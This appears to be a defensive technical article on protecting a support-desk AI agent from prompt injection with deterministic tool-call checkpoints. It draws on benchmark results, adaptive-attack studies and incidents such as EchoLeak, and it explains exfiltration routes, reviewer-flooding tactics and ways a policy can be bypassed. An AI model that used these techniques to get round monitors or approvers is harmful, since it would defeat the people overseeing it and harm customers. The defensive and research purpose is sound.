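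A pattern filter on emails and a limit on refunds can both be deterministic. The filter is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same email, but an attacker can reword the email. The coffee-machine owner could call his instruction a returns policy, a note from the accounts team or a correction to an earlier message, and he could write it in Portuguese. No list of patterns can cover every version. If the model follows any of them, it calls the refund tool for £600, and a £50 limit stops that call however the email is worded.

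This advantage disappears when the argument is free text. A rule that searches the body of an outgoing reply for dangerous advice is still a text filter, even if it runs at the action boundary.

A pattern filter gives repeatable answers, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that Microsoft requires of a deterministic defence. Microsoft's deterministic measures limit what a successful injection can achieve. They include fine-grained permissions on the data its Copilot assistant can use, and a block on leaking data through image URLs. For actions it can't secure this way, Microsoft relies on the user's consent. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

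A deterministic check can also be wrong every time. O'Reilly's article describes ForcedLeak, a flaw that researchers at the security firm Noma disclosed in Salesforce's agent platform in September 2025. The platform allowed the agent to send data only to trusted domains, but one of them had expired. The researchers registered it for about five dollars, and the check then approved sending customer data to them. *Agenra* has a core with machine-checked proofs, but its designers similarly warn that the monitor will correctly follow its rule and use the wrong address if someone compromises the company's address directory.

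Repeatability is still valuable because it makes mistakes easier to find and fix. The shop can test the refund limit with £50.00 and £50.01 and rely on the result until somebody changes the code or policy. If the checkpoint wrongly refuses a customer, a developer can replay the logged call, find the rule responsible and check that the fix works.

### A policy for the support desk

CaMeL and ROPE assume a trusted user whose request the attacker can't alter. The support desk has no such user, because the customer's email is both the request and the possible attack. If the shop gave the email to CaMeL's privileged model or ROPE's router, it would let an attacker help write the plan or the policy. The shop therefore writes a single fixed policy that applies to all tickets and takes the facts it needs from its own systems.

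| Tool | Rule | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Replies go only to the ticket's sender | The address verified by the mail server |
| Lookup | Lookups cover only the sender's account | The account registered to that address |
| Refund | Refunds go only to the original payment method, up to £50 each; beyond £1,000 in a month across all customers, an employee must review them | The payment provider's record of the order, and a running total that the checkpoint keeps |

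The safest way to apply some of these rules is to remove the argument. For a reply, the model needs to supply only the text, and the software can fill in the sender's address. Likewise, the refund tool needs an order number and an amount, but no destination for the money.

The checkpoint has to check the monthly total and add the new refund to it in a single step. Otherwise two refunds processed at the same moment could each pass the check even though together they push the total over the limit.

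| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £40 for the broken kettle | Allow | Within both limits |
| Refund £600 for the coffee machine | Refuse | Above £50 |
| Refund £45 when the month's total stands at £980 | Escalate | The total would reach £1,025 |
| Look up another customer's record | Refuse | Not the sender's account |
| Send a reply to an address given in the email's text | Refuse | Not the ticket's sender |

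The policy has no rule about delivery dates or repeated refunds on one order, so the coffee-machine owner could still try to get several refunds of £50. The monthly total limits how much the shop can lose this way before an employee checks.

All these rules depend on knowing who sent the email. Anderson wrote that the reference monitor likewise assumes the system has already identified its users. The display name doesn't prove who the sender is, since anyone can type any name. If the mail server can't verify the address, the shop should pass the ticket to an employee.

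The rule about recipients is an effective defence against leaks when the attacker is a third party. If an attacker plants instructions in a customer's delivery notes for the agent to send the record to an outside address, the attack fails because the reply tool can write only to the ticket's sender.

Restricting replies to the ticket's sender doesn't work when the sender is the attacker. If the shop had adopted only this rule and left the lookup tool unchanged, the coffee-machine owner could persuade the agent to look up another customer and include her address and order history in its reply. The rule would allow him to receive her data because he sent the ticket. ROPE has a related weakness. In one test, a user asked an agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and hostile text in the article made the agent also send her a phishing link. The verifier allowed the message because the user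 had chosen Alice as the recipient.

Sending refunds only to the original payment method fails for the same reason, because the coffee-machine owner paid with their own card. The limit on the amount stops the £600 refund.

To stop the leak, the shop has to restrict what the agent can read as well as where it can write. If the agent can look up only the sender's account, it has no other customer's record to put in the reply, as long as nothing else brings other customers' data into the prompt. If the shop later let the agent keep notes on customers, the program would have to apply the same restriction whenever it retrieved a note.

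## Measured results for prompt defences and checkpoints

The success rates given so far for prompt defences and for checkpoints come from tests with different agents, tasks and attackers, so comparing them proves little. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, ran both kinds of defence on the same 13 tasks. A single program applied the same rules to every run, judging it by its effects, such as whether a secret had left the system by email.

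The tasks use 12 simulated tools. Some reflect industrial work, since Aljumaily leads AI and cybersecurity at an Iraqi oil company. In one task the agent reports on a pressure reading, and in another it changes a setpoint, the value a machine is supposed to hold.

### The set-up

The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each attack episode, the model read realistic tool results that contained an injected instruction, and had up to six turns to propose tool calls. Every call passed through the defence under test. Each defence was tested on 156 attack episodes per model (an average of twelve per task) and 78 episodes without an attack.

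The prompt defences were a guardrail (a warning in the prompt), the guardrail with spotlighting, and spotlighting with a detector. Spotlighting here means datamarking, and the detector was the same Qwen model prompted to classify text. The four checkpoints were a tool allow-list, naive argument checks, hardened argument checks, and a task-bound checkpoint that combined task-specific permissions with data-flow rules. The last set-up put the task-bound checkpoint behind spotlighting and the detector.

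The study measures separately how often the model proposed the attacker's call and how often the attacker's goal was achieved. At the support desk, the model's request for a £600 refund would count towards the first figure, and the payment towards the second. A prompt defence mainly has to lower the first figure, while a checkpoint can keep the second low without changing the first.

The program counted a proposal only if it was the attacker's call, so the model's own mistakes did not count. To check this rule, two authors labelled 200 attack episodes by hand, and each agreed with the program on at least 96% of them. Most disagreements involved paraphrased or malformed attempts at the attacker's goal, which the program tends to miss.

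### Proposed and executed attacks

| Defence | 1.5B: attacker's call proposed | 1.5B: goal achieved | 7B: attacker's call proposed | 7B: goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Prompt guardrail | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Guardrail and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool allow-list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
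| Naive argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound checkpoint | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Task-bound checkpoint, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the task-bound checkpoint in place, the models proposed the attacker's call about as often as they did with no defence, the smaller model in 64% of episodes and the larger in 84%. The attacker achieved the goal in 1.3% of episodes (2) with the smaller model and 7.7% (12) with the larger. In all of these, the injected text made the agent falsify the pressure report, which the policy allowed it to write. If each task had twelve attack episodes, the larger model falsified the report in all twelve.

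Two details of the method make these figures look better than they should. The program counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it missed paraphrases. The task-bound checkpoint also enforces the same list of permissions that the program used to classify actions as authorised. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the checkpoint's near-zero failure rate is partly a result of this overlap. If the shop tested its refund limit this way and counted only refunds above £50 as harmful, the test would miss the coffee-machine owner collecting several refunds of £50.

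A checkpoint isn't always better than a prompt. On the larger model, 67% of attacks succeeded against the allow-list and 55% against the guardrail, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Argument checks let through far fewer attacks, about 10% on the smaller model and just over 20% on the larger.

The prompt guardrail had no measurable effect on the smaller model. On the larger model, which comes from the same family and received the same attacks, the guardrail reduced the share of episodes in which the model proposed the attacker's call from 86% to 55%.

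### Spotlighting with a detector

On the larger model, spotlighting with a detector did better than any checkpoint on its own. None of the 156 attacks succeeded, compared with 12 against the task-bound checkpoint, and the agent completed all its ordinary tasks. This defence also protected the pressure report, which the checkpoint could not do because it allowed the agent to write the report.

The same combination was much weaker on the smaller model. Attacks succeeded in 10% of episodes, and the agent completed only 37% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 50% with no defence. The detector was the agent's own model with a different prompt, and the smaller model was probably a poor classifier. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) cites published runs on GPT-4o, a more capable model, in which a detector also reduced completion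 of ordinary tasks, from 67.1% to 42.1%, and 7.9% of attacks still succeeded.

The zero also applies only to static attacks, which the researchers wrote in advance and did not revise in response to the detector. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks and defeated each detector they tested in most cases. Even for static attacks, no successes in 156 episodes is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

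### Ordinary tasks

The larger model completed 95–100% of its ordinary tasks under every defence, including 99% behind the task-bound checkpoint.

The smaller model completed 71% of its ordinary tasks with the task-bound checkpoint and 50% without it. Without a checkpoint, it broke the rules in 40% of episodes even with no attacker involved. The checkpoint blocked the rule-breaking calls, which evidently helped it complete some tasks. Adding spotlighting and the detector lowered completion to 44%.

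The researchers ran 78 ordinary episodes per defence instead of the planned 104, so these percentages are rough. The measured improvement was from 50% to 71%, but the true improvement could be from 5 to 35 percentage points.

### Ten attempts

Aljumaily and colleagues also calculated an attacker's chance of success over ten attempts, using the kind of attack that worked best against each defence. They based this on the measured success rate for each task, assuming that attempts were independent, and did not run ten attempts in a row.

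| Defence | 1.5B: one attempt | 1.5B: ten attempts | 7B: one attempt | 7B: ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt guardrail | 67% | 91% | 77% | 85% |
| Guardrail and spotlighting | 52% | 84% | 44% | 60% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 21% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Hardened argument checks | 12% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Task-bound checkpoint | 4% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

With the checkpoints, the attack success rate stops rising after repeated attempts because the same call always gets the same answer. The rates of 23% and 8% correspond to three and one of the 13 tasks. On the larger model, the attacks that could pass the hardened checks or the task-bound checkpoint succeeded on the first attempt, and the rest would have failed no matter how often they were repeated. On the smaller model, repetition helps only until the model has complied on each task where the checkpoint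 lets the attack through.

With so few tasks, the margins of error are wide. For the task-bound checkpoint on the larger model, the interval runs from 0% to 23%. The detector's intervals on that model are 0% to 0% only because they come from resampling the observed episodes, which contained no successes.

### Rewritten calls

An attacker who can't succeed by repeating a call may succeed by writing it differently. The researchers ran the checkpoints' code on 33 attack variants, all harmful if not blocked. The allow-list let through 27, the naive argument checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound checkpoint 1.

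These counts come from real code, but no language model chose the variants. When the Qwen models produced the calls, the naive and hardened checks performed almost identically, because the models did not try encoding the arguments in different ways. If the shop tested its checkpoint only with simple malicious emails, it might conclude that it didn't need to convert "5000p" and "£50" to the same amount. An attacker who tried different formats could then get past the checkpoint.

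The 33 variants are not a random sample of what attackers will try, so the counts rank the four checkpoints but don't predict how often each will fail.

### Simulated attackers and reviewers

The study's other results come from a simulation that kept the same tools, checkpoints and judging program but replaced the language model with a formula for the probability of obeying an injected instruction. The formula assumed that prompt defences weaken as the attacker keeps trying. Under this assumption, a persistent adaptive attacker eventually defeated every combination of prompt defences in 100% of runs.

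That result follows largely from the assumption. In a simpler simulation by the same researchers, where spotlighting did not weaken this way, attacks succeeded against it about 22–45% of the time. The real runs also contradict the assumption, since no attack got past the larger model's detector. But those attacks were static, so the runs don't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who adapts.

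A direct test also contradicted the formula's assumption that a model becomes more likely to obey as attacks move up a scale of strength. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-1.5B six kinds of injected instruction, 24 times each. Without a guardrail, the model obeyed 50% of the time when the instruction claimed to come from the document's owner, but only 4% of the time when it was presented as an urgent system notice, which the scale ranked as stronger. When the researchers reran the simulation with the measured rates, an attacker who used the best wording ten times got past the prompt guardrail in 99.5% of runs and the task-bound checkpoint in 7.7%. The attacker got past spotlighting with a detector in 86.5% of runs, but that figure depends on a guess that the detector catches 60% of attacks.

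The simulation of a compromised model assumes that the model does whatever the attacker wants, so it doesn't need a formula for obedience. In this simulation, the prompt defences failed in every run. Attacks succeeded on 12 of the 13 tasks behind the allow-list, 8 behind the hardened argument checks and 3 behind the task-bound checkpoint. None of those 3 successes was severe, and the average harm with the task-bound checkpoint was 0.69 on a ten-point scale, compared with 10 for the prompt defences.

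That protection depended on a complete policy. Average harm rose to 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and to 3.21 when the chance was 40%.

Human approval appears only in the simulation, which represents the reviewer as a probability of missing a harmful action, and this probability rises with the reviewer's workload. Adding a reviewer to the task-bound checkpoint made no difference when tool severity alone triggered a review, but it reduced average harm by 62% when the agent's contact with untrusted data triggered one.

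When a reviewer worked without a checkpoint, an attacker who flooded the reviewer with requests eventually got a severe action approved in every run. Limiting each episode to one approval request reduced the attacker's success rate to 17%, but with a limit of eight it was still 98%. The exact figures depend on the assumed reviewer. The shop could easily add a request limit to its own checkpoint.

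### A measured adaptive attack

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested a checkpoint called Progent against an attack designed to defeat it. Progent checks each tool call with ordinary code but lets a language model write and update the rules. The attack was meant to make this model add permission for a harmful action by presenting the action as a necessary step that someone had already approved.

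Qwen2.5-7B both ran the agent and wrote the rules. Averaged over three runs, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that disguising the instruction made it less forceful, so the agent followed it less often. The 2.6% may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

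Narisetty and colleagues set out to reproduce and extend an adaptive test by Progent's own designers, who reported success rates of roughly 0.5–4.2%. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls check, is therefore not quite right to call the test by Narisetty and colleagues the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor. Both tests had a potential conflict of interest, because Progent's designers were testing their own system and Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds security tools of this kind.

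### LivePI

The Qwen models are far less capable than those in current products. In *LivePI* (May 2026), Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban tested five much larger models in a more realistic setting. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine and connected it to working email, chat, code-hosting and cryptocurrency accounts that they controlled.

Each of the 169 cases combines a channel the agent reads, a way of presenting the attack and a harmful goal. The goals include forwarding a summary of the inbox, switching off the machine's firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. An attack counted as successful only if the agent followed the injected instruction and completed the harmful action.

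| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web notes | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

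The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of channels. The email figures, from 2% to 20%, are the most relevant to the support desk. Every group-chat attack worked, at least partly because OpenClaw gave messages from any group member the user role in the prompt, whereas it marked email text as a tool result. Switching to a better model might not fix this kind of mislabelling.

The researchers then gave the GPT-5.3-Codex agent two layers of defence, both written in ordinary code. The first searches text for six families of injection patterns before the model reads it. The second is a checkpoint that allows a call, blocks it or holds it for human review. When several rules apply, the checkpoint applies the strictest decision. With both layers in place, the share of successful attacks fell from 27.2% to zero.

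To measure the effect on ordinary work, the researchers ran the protected agent on a separate set of 123 tasks. The checkpoint held 8 of the agent's 899 tool calls for review and blocked 1. The rules the researchers had added didn't cover many of the tools in those tasks, so an agent that handles sensitive resources all day would probably be interrupted more often.

The zero is weaker evidence for checkpoints than it looks. The pattern search can stop an attack before the model proposes anything, and its results also feed into the checkpoint's decisions, so the overall figure doesn't show how much either layer contributed. The researchers wrote seven of the rules for resources that the attacks targeted, including wallets, firewall settings and email. The zero also seems to count calls held for review as stopped, though a person must still refuse them. GPT-5.3 judged the outcomes with help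 from deterministic checks, and it belongs to the same family as the agent's model, which could bias its judgments.

### Where the two studies agree

In both studies, the success rate of identical injection attacks varied widely between models. No tested attack succeeded in either study when the researchers combined screening of the text with a strict check on actions, and on the more capable models this combination interfered little with ordinary work.

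The Qwen study gives evidence about the checkpoint alone, because its models kept proposing the attacker's calls and the checkpoint refused nearly all of them. LivePI tests current channels and more capable models, but it can't separate the effects of the two layers.

Both teams wrote their policies with the test's tasks or attacks in mind, and neither tested its defences on a real model against an attacker who adapted to them. The shop must write its refund rules before it knows which emails will arrive, so its first policy will probably miss more than theirs did.

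## What a checkpoint does not stop

Suppose a customer received a £40 kettle last week in perfect condition. They email the support desk with a question about limescale and add a paragraph that leads the model to request a full refund. The order is real, the amount is below £50, the refund fits within the monthly limit, and the money goes back to the original card, so the checkpoint allows it, as designed. This is in-policy misuse, a harmful action that satisfies every rule of the policy.

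The checkpoint needs no repair in that case. In other cases, harm gets through because somebody wrote an incomplete policy, connected a tool in the wrong place or approved a request without reading it. The table separates the limits of a correct checkpoint from faults that the shop could in principle fix.

| Class | Kind | Cause | Instance at the support desk | Control that could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
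| In-policy misuse | Limit | The code has the same facts for deserved and undeserved actions | A £40 refund for a working kettle | More evidence, such as the returned goods; a cap on total refunds |
| False text | Limit | The rules cover where a message goes, but can't judge its meaning | A reply with dangerous advice on descaling | Approved wording for risky subjects |
| Path that avoids the checkpoint | Fault | An effect doesn't depend on the call that the code checks | A "cancel order" tool that triggers a full refund | A check directly in front of the payment provider |
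| Policy too broad or missing a rule | Fault | The policy's author left something out, or the default is to allow | Twelve refunds of £50 on one coffee machine | Rules on delivery dates and repeat refunds; refusal by default |
| Wrong provenance label | Fault | Software records the wrong origin | A forwarded customer email that counts as a staff instruction | Separate labels for each part of a message |
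| Careless or exhausted approver | Fault | Too many requests, or misleading descriptions | An employee approves a refund without reading it | Fewer requests, described from the shop's own records |
| Refusal of legitimate work | Fault | A rule is too strict, or the checkpoint has an error | No refund for an £80 toaster that arrived broken | Escalation instead of refusal; monitoring of refusals |

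Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a well-documented example of such a control, is open-source software that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy before the call runs. Microsoft (2026) announced it in April as the first toolkit to address all ten risks on OWASP's list for agent applications. Microsoft says the toolkit is still in public preview, so details may change.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* is more cautious than the announcement and lists nine residual risks. Four would apply to almost any checkpoint:

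- policies that are valid but too permissive
- human approvers who make unsafe decisions under time pressure
- outside tools that behave unsafely within their allowed scope
- differences between the documented controls and what an organisation actually runs

Two more concern the documents an agent reads and the credentials it keeps between tasks. The remaining three are narrower and cover physical machines, streaming data and an inconsistency in how the toolkit names agents.

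### Deserved and undeserved refunds

A checkpoint's decision can be written as

d(c, s)

where c is the proposed call and s is the set of facts the checkpoint can look up. For the buyer of the working kettle, c is a £40 refund and s records a £40 kettle delivered last week. For a customer whose kettle really did arrive broken, c and s are the same in every respect that the policy considers. The checkpoint is deterministic, so it has to allow both refunds or refuse both.

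Stricter argument checks can't solve this. Lowering the limit to £30 would also stop the honest refund, and checking the order number more carefully wouldn't help because the number is correct. The shop can separate the two cases only by adding a fact that differs between them, such as a warehouse record that the kettle came back damaged. For a cheap kettle, the postage and inspection might cost more than the fraud. Without such a fact, the shop has to limit the loss, as it does by capping automatic refunds at £1,000 a month.

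Google Cloud offers "semantic governance" policies, which approve a permitted call only if it also matches the trusted user's intent and the constraints set for the agent. This check is presumably less predictable than a £50 limit because it requires interpreting language. It suits an assistant that has an honest user but reads hostile material. At the support desk, the check would use the customer's intent, which is to get £40, so it would not stop the call. The shop would have to rely on the constraints, and checking those raises the same problem of missing evidence.

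### False text in a permitted message

The shop's checkpoint controls who receives a reply but not what the reply says, so text planted in a product page or delivery note could still lead the agent to give an innocent customer dangerous descaling advice, much as the falsified pressure report got through in the Qwen tests.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges this. The toolkit governs tool calls, not what agents "think or say", so it doesn't detect invented content in the arguments of an allowed call. It can search those arguments for blocked patterns, which may catch something with a recognisable form, such as a card number, but not bad advice.

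The log doesn't help much either. The toolkit records what the agent attempted and whether the policy allowed it, but doesn't verify the result. For the descaling reply, such a log would show a permitted message that the tool sent successfully.

False text can also cause harm by misleading an employee. If the agent summarises tickets for staff, an injected paragraph might make it write that a colleague has already promised the customer a £600 refund. An employee who believes this can pay the refund through the payment provider's website, where the agent's checkpoint doesn't apply.

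One remedy is to replace free text with a list of employee-approved answers for questions about electricity, heat or chemicals. The model would select an answer from the list, and the reply tool would receive its number, which code can check. The model might still select the wrong answer, but it couldn't compose a dangerous new one. Customers with unusual questions would have to wait for an employee.

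### Paths that avoid the checkpoint

If the shop later adds a tool for cancelling orders, the checkpoint will receive a call with an order number and no amount. The shop's order system might automatically refund the full price of a cancelled order. The coffee-machine owner could then get his £600 without the agent calling the refund tool. The new tool works as designed, which makes it an example of the outside tools on Microsoft's list. The shop can prevent this by putting the refund limits directly in front of the payment provider, so that they apply to every refund.

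General-purpose tools create the same problem on a larger scale. An agent that can contact any web address and obtain the payment credentials can issue refunds without a refund tool. In its guidance on Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, Microsoft (2026) lists "governance bypass" as a danger of agents that send web requests with risky settings, and recommends data policies that restrict the connections an agent may use.

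A check can also run too late. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs an add-on's setup code before checking whether the add-on has permission to run. A refund tool that emailed "your refund is on its way" before consulting the checkpoint would have the same fault. The checkpoint could still stop the payment, but the customer would already have a written promise.

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Schneider used as an example, leaked data without a tool call to send it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an assistant that could read its user's emails and files but couldn't send email on its own. A stranger's email could still make it include confidential data in the web address of an image in its reply. The user's software fetched the image automatically when it displayed the reply, and the request carried the data to the attacker.

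Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text and two deterministic controls on the output. One removed outside links from replies but missed one valid way of writing them. The other let the user's software load images only from approved domains, but an approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses on request. Salesforce's ForcedLeak flaw also involved an allow-list that trusted a domain it shouldn't have. In both products, the code applied its rule consistently, but the rule didn't cover what its designers wanted to prevent.

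Researchers at Aim Security reported EchoLeak privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and links of the kind previously missed from incoming outside content. They also suggest tagging outside text and instructing the model never to obey it. This is an instruction-following defence much like spotlighting, although they present it as a hard separation. Their proposal for stricter limits on what a displayed reply may load suits the failure better, because it works even if the model obeys the attacker.

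Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes them to a combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Schneider recommends checking every type of session an agent runs for this combination, and removing one of the three parts wherever all three are present. At the shop, a screen that shows employees the agent's summaries could become a way to send data out if it loads images from the web. Displaying the summaries as plain text would prevent this.

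### Policies that allow too much

The coffee-machine owner can still recover his whole £600 in twelve refunds of £50, which fits within the monthly limit of £1,000 if few other customers have had refunds. Unlike in the case of the working kettle, the shop's records already contain the facts it needs, which are the delivery date and the earlier refunds, so a developer can write rules that stop him. Missing rules also increased the harm in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation.

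Some missing rules concern sequences of calls. In Microsoft's example, a policy lets an agent read a database and post messages to Slack. The agent could read the customer list and post it in a public channel, and the toolkit would approve each step. The toolkit can limit the number of calls, but this leak needs only two. Microsoft says it is working on policies that evaluate whole sequences. The shop's monthly total is a simple rule of this type.

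A policy can also be absent. Microsoft lists four states in which the toolkit is installed but doesn't effectively enforce its rules. An outside red team, Periculo, identified them.

| State | Effect | Microsoft's advice |
|---|---|---|
| No policy loaded | The toolkit allows every action | Always load policy files, and use strict mode in production |
| Permissive mode in production | The toolkit allows actions by default | Keep permissive mode for development and testing |
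| A tool registered under an unexpected name | Rules that use the expected name don't apply | Use strict mode, and match names by pattern |
| Toolkit imported but not configured | The system appears to be "governed" without any rules | Run the toolkit's diagnostic commands to check enforcement |

Strict mode blocks any action that no rule explicitly allows. Without it, a developer at the shop could add the toolkit, forget to load the refund policy and still see "governed" on the dashboard. The agent would then issue the £600 refund as if it had no checkpoint.

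Microsoft's draft specification *Agent OS Policy Engine* (May 2026) requires the engine to allow actions when no policy is loaded. When a policy is loaded, the engine still allows actions that match no rule unless the policy's author changes that default. In a separate setting, an empty list of allowed tools permits all tools. Because of these defaults, adding the toolkit to a working agent breaks nothing at first, which makes it easy to adopt but also means that a missing policy may go unnoticed.

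Small mistakes in a rule can have the same effect. Under the specification, a condition that refers to a missing field counts as false and raises no error. Suppose the shop refuses refunds where "refund_amount" exceeds 50, but its software calls that field "amount". The rule never applies, and the default allows the £600 refund. A high-priority rule permitting refunds for loyal customers would also override the £50 limit, because by default the rule with the highest priority wins, whether it allows or refuses. The specification also has a setting in which any refusal wins, and describes it as the safest.

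The engine treats errors more strictly than missing policies. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a design decision record, requires the engine to refuse the action after any unexpected error, and no setting can change this. A damaged policy file should therefore stop refunds, even though a missing one lets them all through.

The draft specification is less clear about what the engine should do when the outside policy services it consults fail. In one passage, the engine should refuse if it has trouble communicating with them. In another, it should use the default action, which may be "allow", if all of them return errors. A team that relies on such a service should switch it off in a test to see what the engine does.

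The shop can detect most of these faults with a test each time the agent starts. The program proposes a refund of £50.01 on a dummy order, and the agent starts only if the checkpoint refuses the refund. This tests whether enforcement is working, which a dashboard may not show, but it won't reveal that a needed rule was never written.

### Wrong provenance labels

An employee receives the coffee-machine owner's email in her own inbox and forwards it to the support address. The mail server correctly verifies her as the sender, so the agent program labels the whole message as coming from staff, even though the customer wrote the forwarded paragraph. If the policy lets staff request refunds above £50, that paragraph now has an employee's authority.

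Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes a newer policy layer for the toolkit that can restrict where data goes according to its origin. The surrounding program tracks that origin and supplies the labels. The policy engine decides from what it receives, so it can't correct a wrong label.

Labels can be missing as well as wrong. In its list of limitations, Microsoft describes an agent that finds a confidential personnel document with a permitted search tool and summarises it in a permitted Slack message. The toolkit allows both actions because it doesn't enforce confidentiality labels on retrieved documents. Microsoft recommends adding a separate system that classifies documents before the agent reads them.

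Even an accurate label may fail to match a rule. The toolkit's Python and .NET versions give agents identifiers with one prefix, while its TypeScript, Rust and Go versions use another. A rule written for the first prefix doesn't apply to agents with the second, so a rule meant to refuse an action won't refuse it for them.

For the forwarded email, the safest approach is to label each part separately and give mixed text the label of its least trusted part. Staff would then have to request large refunds through an internal form instead of by email. This would be less convenient, but the system would no longer give a customer's words the authority of an employee's.

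### Careless or exhausted approvers

There is good reason not to treat human approval as a dependable last check for cases that the rules don't cover. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports a year of tests in which the company's red team attacked working agents. Bypassing human approval was the failure the testers exploited most consistently. The finding doesn't give a failure rate for approval in general, because Microsoft doesn't publish counts and a red team looks for weak systems and weak points.

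The testers succeeded partly by exploiting consent fatigue, in which a person who has approved many harmless requests stops reading them. They also used sequences of small steps, none of which clearly needed review although the combined result did. In some systems the decision to ask for approval was probabilistic, and the testers manipulated it so that nobody was asked. The shop avoids this last weakness because ordinary code decides when to escalate.

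The shop is more exposed to reviewer fatigue. An attacker who collects several £50 refunds early in the month uses up the monthly total sooner, so an employee has to review a long queue of mostly honest requests.

The attacker's text can also influence what the employee reads if the approval screen shows a summary by the agent. Microsoft recommends describing the request from the underlying tool call instead. At the shop, the screen might read "£50 refund on a coffee machine delivered eight months ago, fourth refund on this order", with every fact taken from the order records. Microsoft also advises splitting combined actions into separate requests, requiring stronger approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and watching for unusual numbers of requests.

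Attackers can avoid approval more easily when they know what triggers it. In many of the red team's most damaging attacks, the agent had first revealed details of its design, often just because the testers asked. If the checkpoint's refusal message includes the shop's £50 limit, the model may repeat it to the customer. The shop could return a vaguer explanation, but it should still set the limit assuming that attackers know it.

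### Refusal of legitimate work

The shop's policy refuses every refund above £50, including one for an £80 toaster that arrived broken yesterday. The limit that stops the coffee-machine owner also stops this customer, so the agent cannot give her the refund she is owed. Sending refunds above £50 to an employee would solve her problem, provided the shop first checks the delivery date to keep obviously late claims out of the queue. But it would also add to the workload of the person whose attention the shop relies on.

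In ADR 0013, Microsoft accepts that a faulty rule or a misconfigured service will also block legitimate actions until somebody repairs it. It does so because the failure is immediate and visible, whereas an error that let actions through might go unnoticed. This reasoning is sound for an error that stops all refunds, since the shop would hear about it within hours. It works less well for a rule that runs correctly but is too strict. The customer with the toaster is politely refused, the log records a correct decision, and she may shop elsewhere next time without complaining.

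Refusing on errors gives an attacker another way to do harm. An attacker whose email makes the checkpoint fail can't get a refund with it, but might delay other customers' refunds if the fault affects more than one ticket. The shop can contain this by handling each ticket separately and passing failed ones to an employee. It should also review a sample of refusals each month, including those the policy required, because wrongful refusals don't appear in the payment records.

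## Updating the threat model when the checkpoint goes in

Before the shop installed the checkpoint, its threat model had this entry for emails like the coffee-machine owner's.

| Field | Entry T1, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Threat | A person who can email the support address puts instructions in a message that lead the model to request a refund the shop doesn't owe |
| Category | Tampering |
| Location | Email text entering the prompt |
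| Control | A sentence in the system prompt telling the model to ignore refund rules in emails |
| Assumption | The model ignores instructions in emails |
| Evidence | The attack success rate that the model's developer published |
| Status | Mitigated |

The quickest update would be to add "checkpoint" to the list of controls. But the entry would still contain the old assumption, and nobody reading it could tell which harms the new code prevents. A proper revision takes seven steps:

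1. Record what changed and how much of the threat model it affects.
2. Add the checkpoint to the diagram at the action boundary, and move the model out of the trusted parts.
3. Replace the assumption about the model with assumptions that somebody can test.
4. Split the old threat according to what the checkpoint does about it.
5. Apply STRIDE to the checkpoint itself.
6. Link each claim to a test, and run the tests.
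7. Decide what to do with the old defence, then write the new entry.

### The scope of the change

According to OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, a team's answers to "What can go wrong?" probably still hold if the team hasn't changed the architecture, added a process or data flow, or altered the structure of the data it transmits. The checkpoint is a new process with several new data flows, so adding it requires a review of the threat model.

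*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a ten-phase procedure based on Huang's seven layers, also specifies where to restart after a change. A team that adds a component must repeat the architecture analysis and every later phase, but a team that changes the code of an existing control only has to confirm that the control still works. The shop therefore has to repeat those phases now, because the checkpoint is a new component. When a developer later tidies up the checkpoint's code, the shop only has to confirm that the checkpoint still works.

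The procedure also requires a version number, a date and a list of changes since the previous version. The shop's note might read, "Version 2 adds a checkpoint between the model and its tools, and moves the payment credentials out of the agent program."

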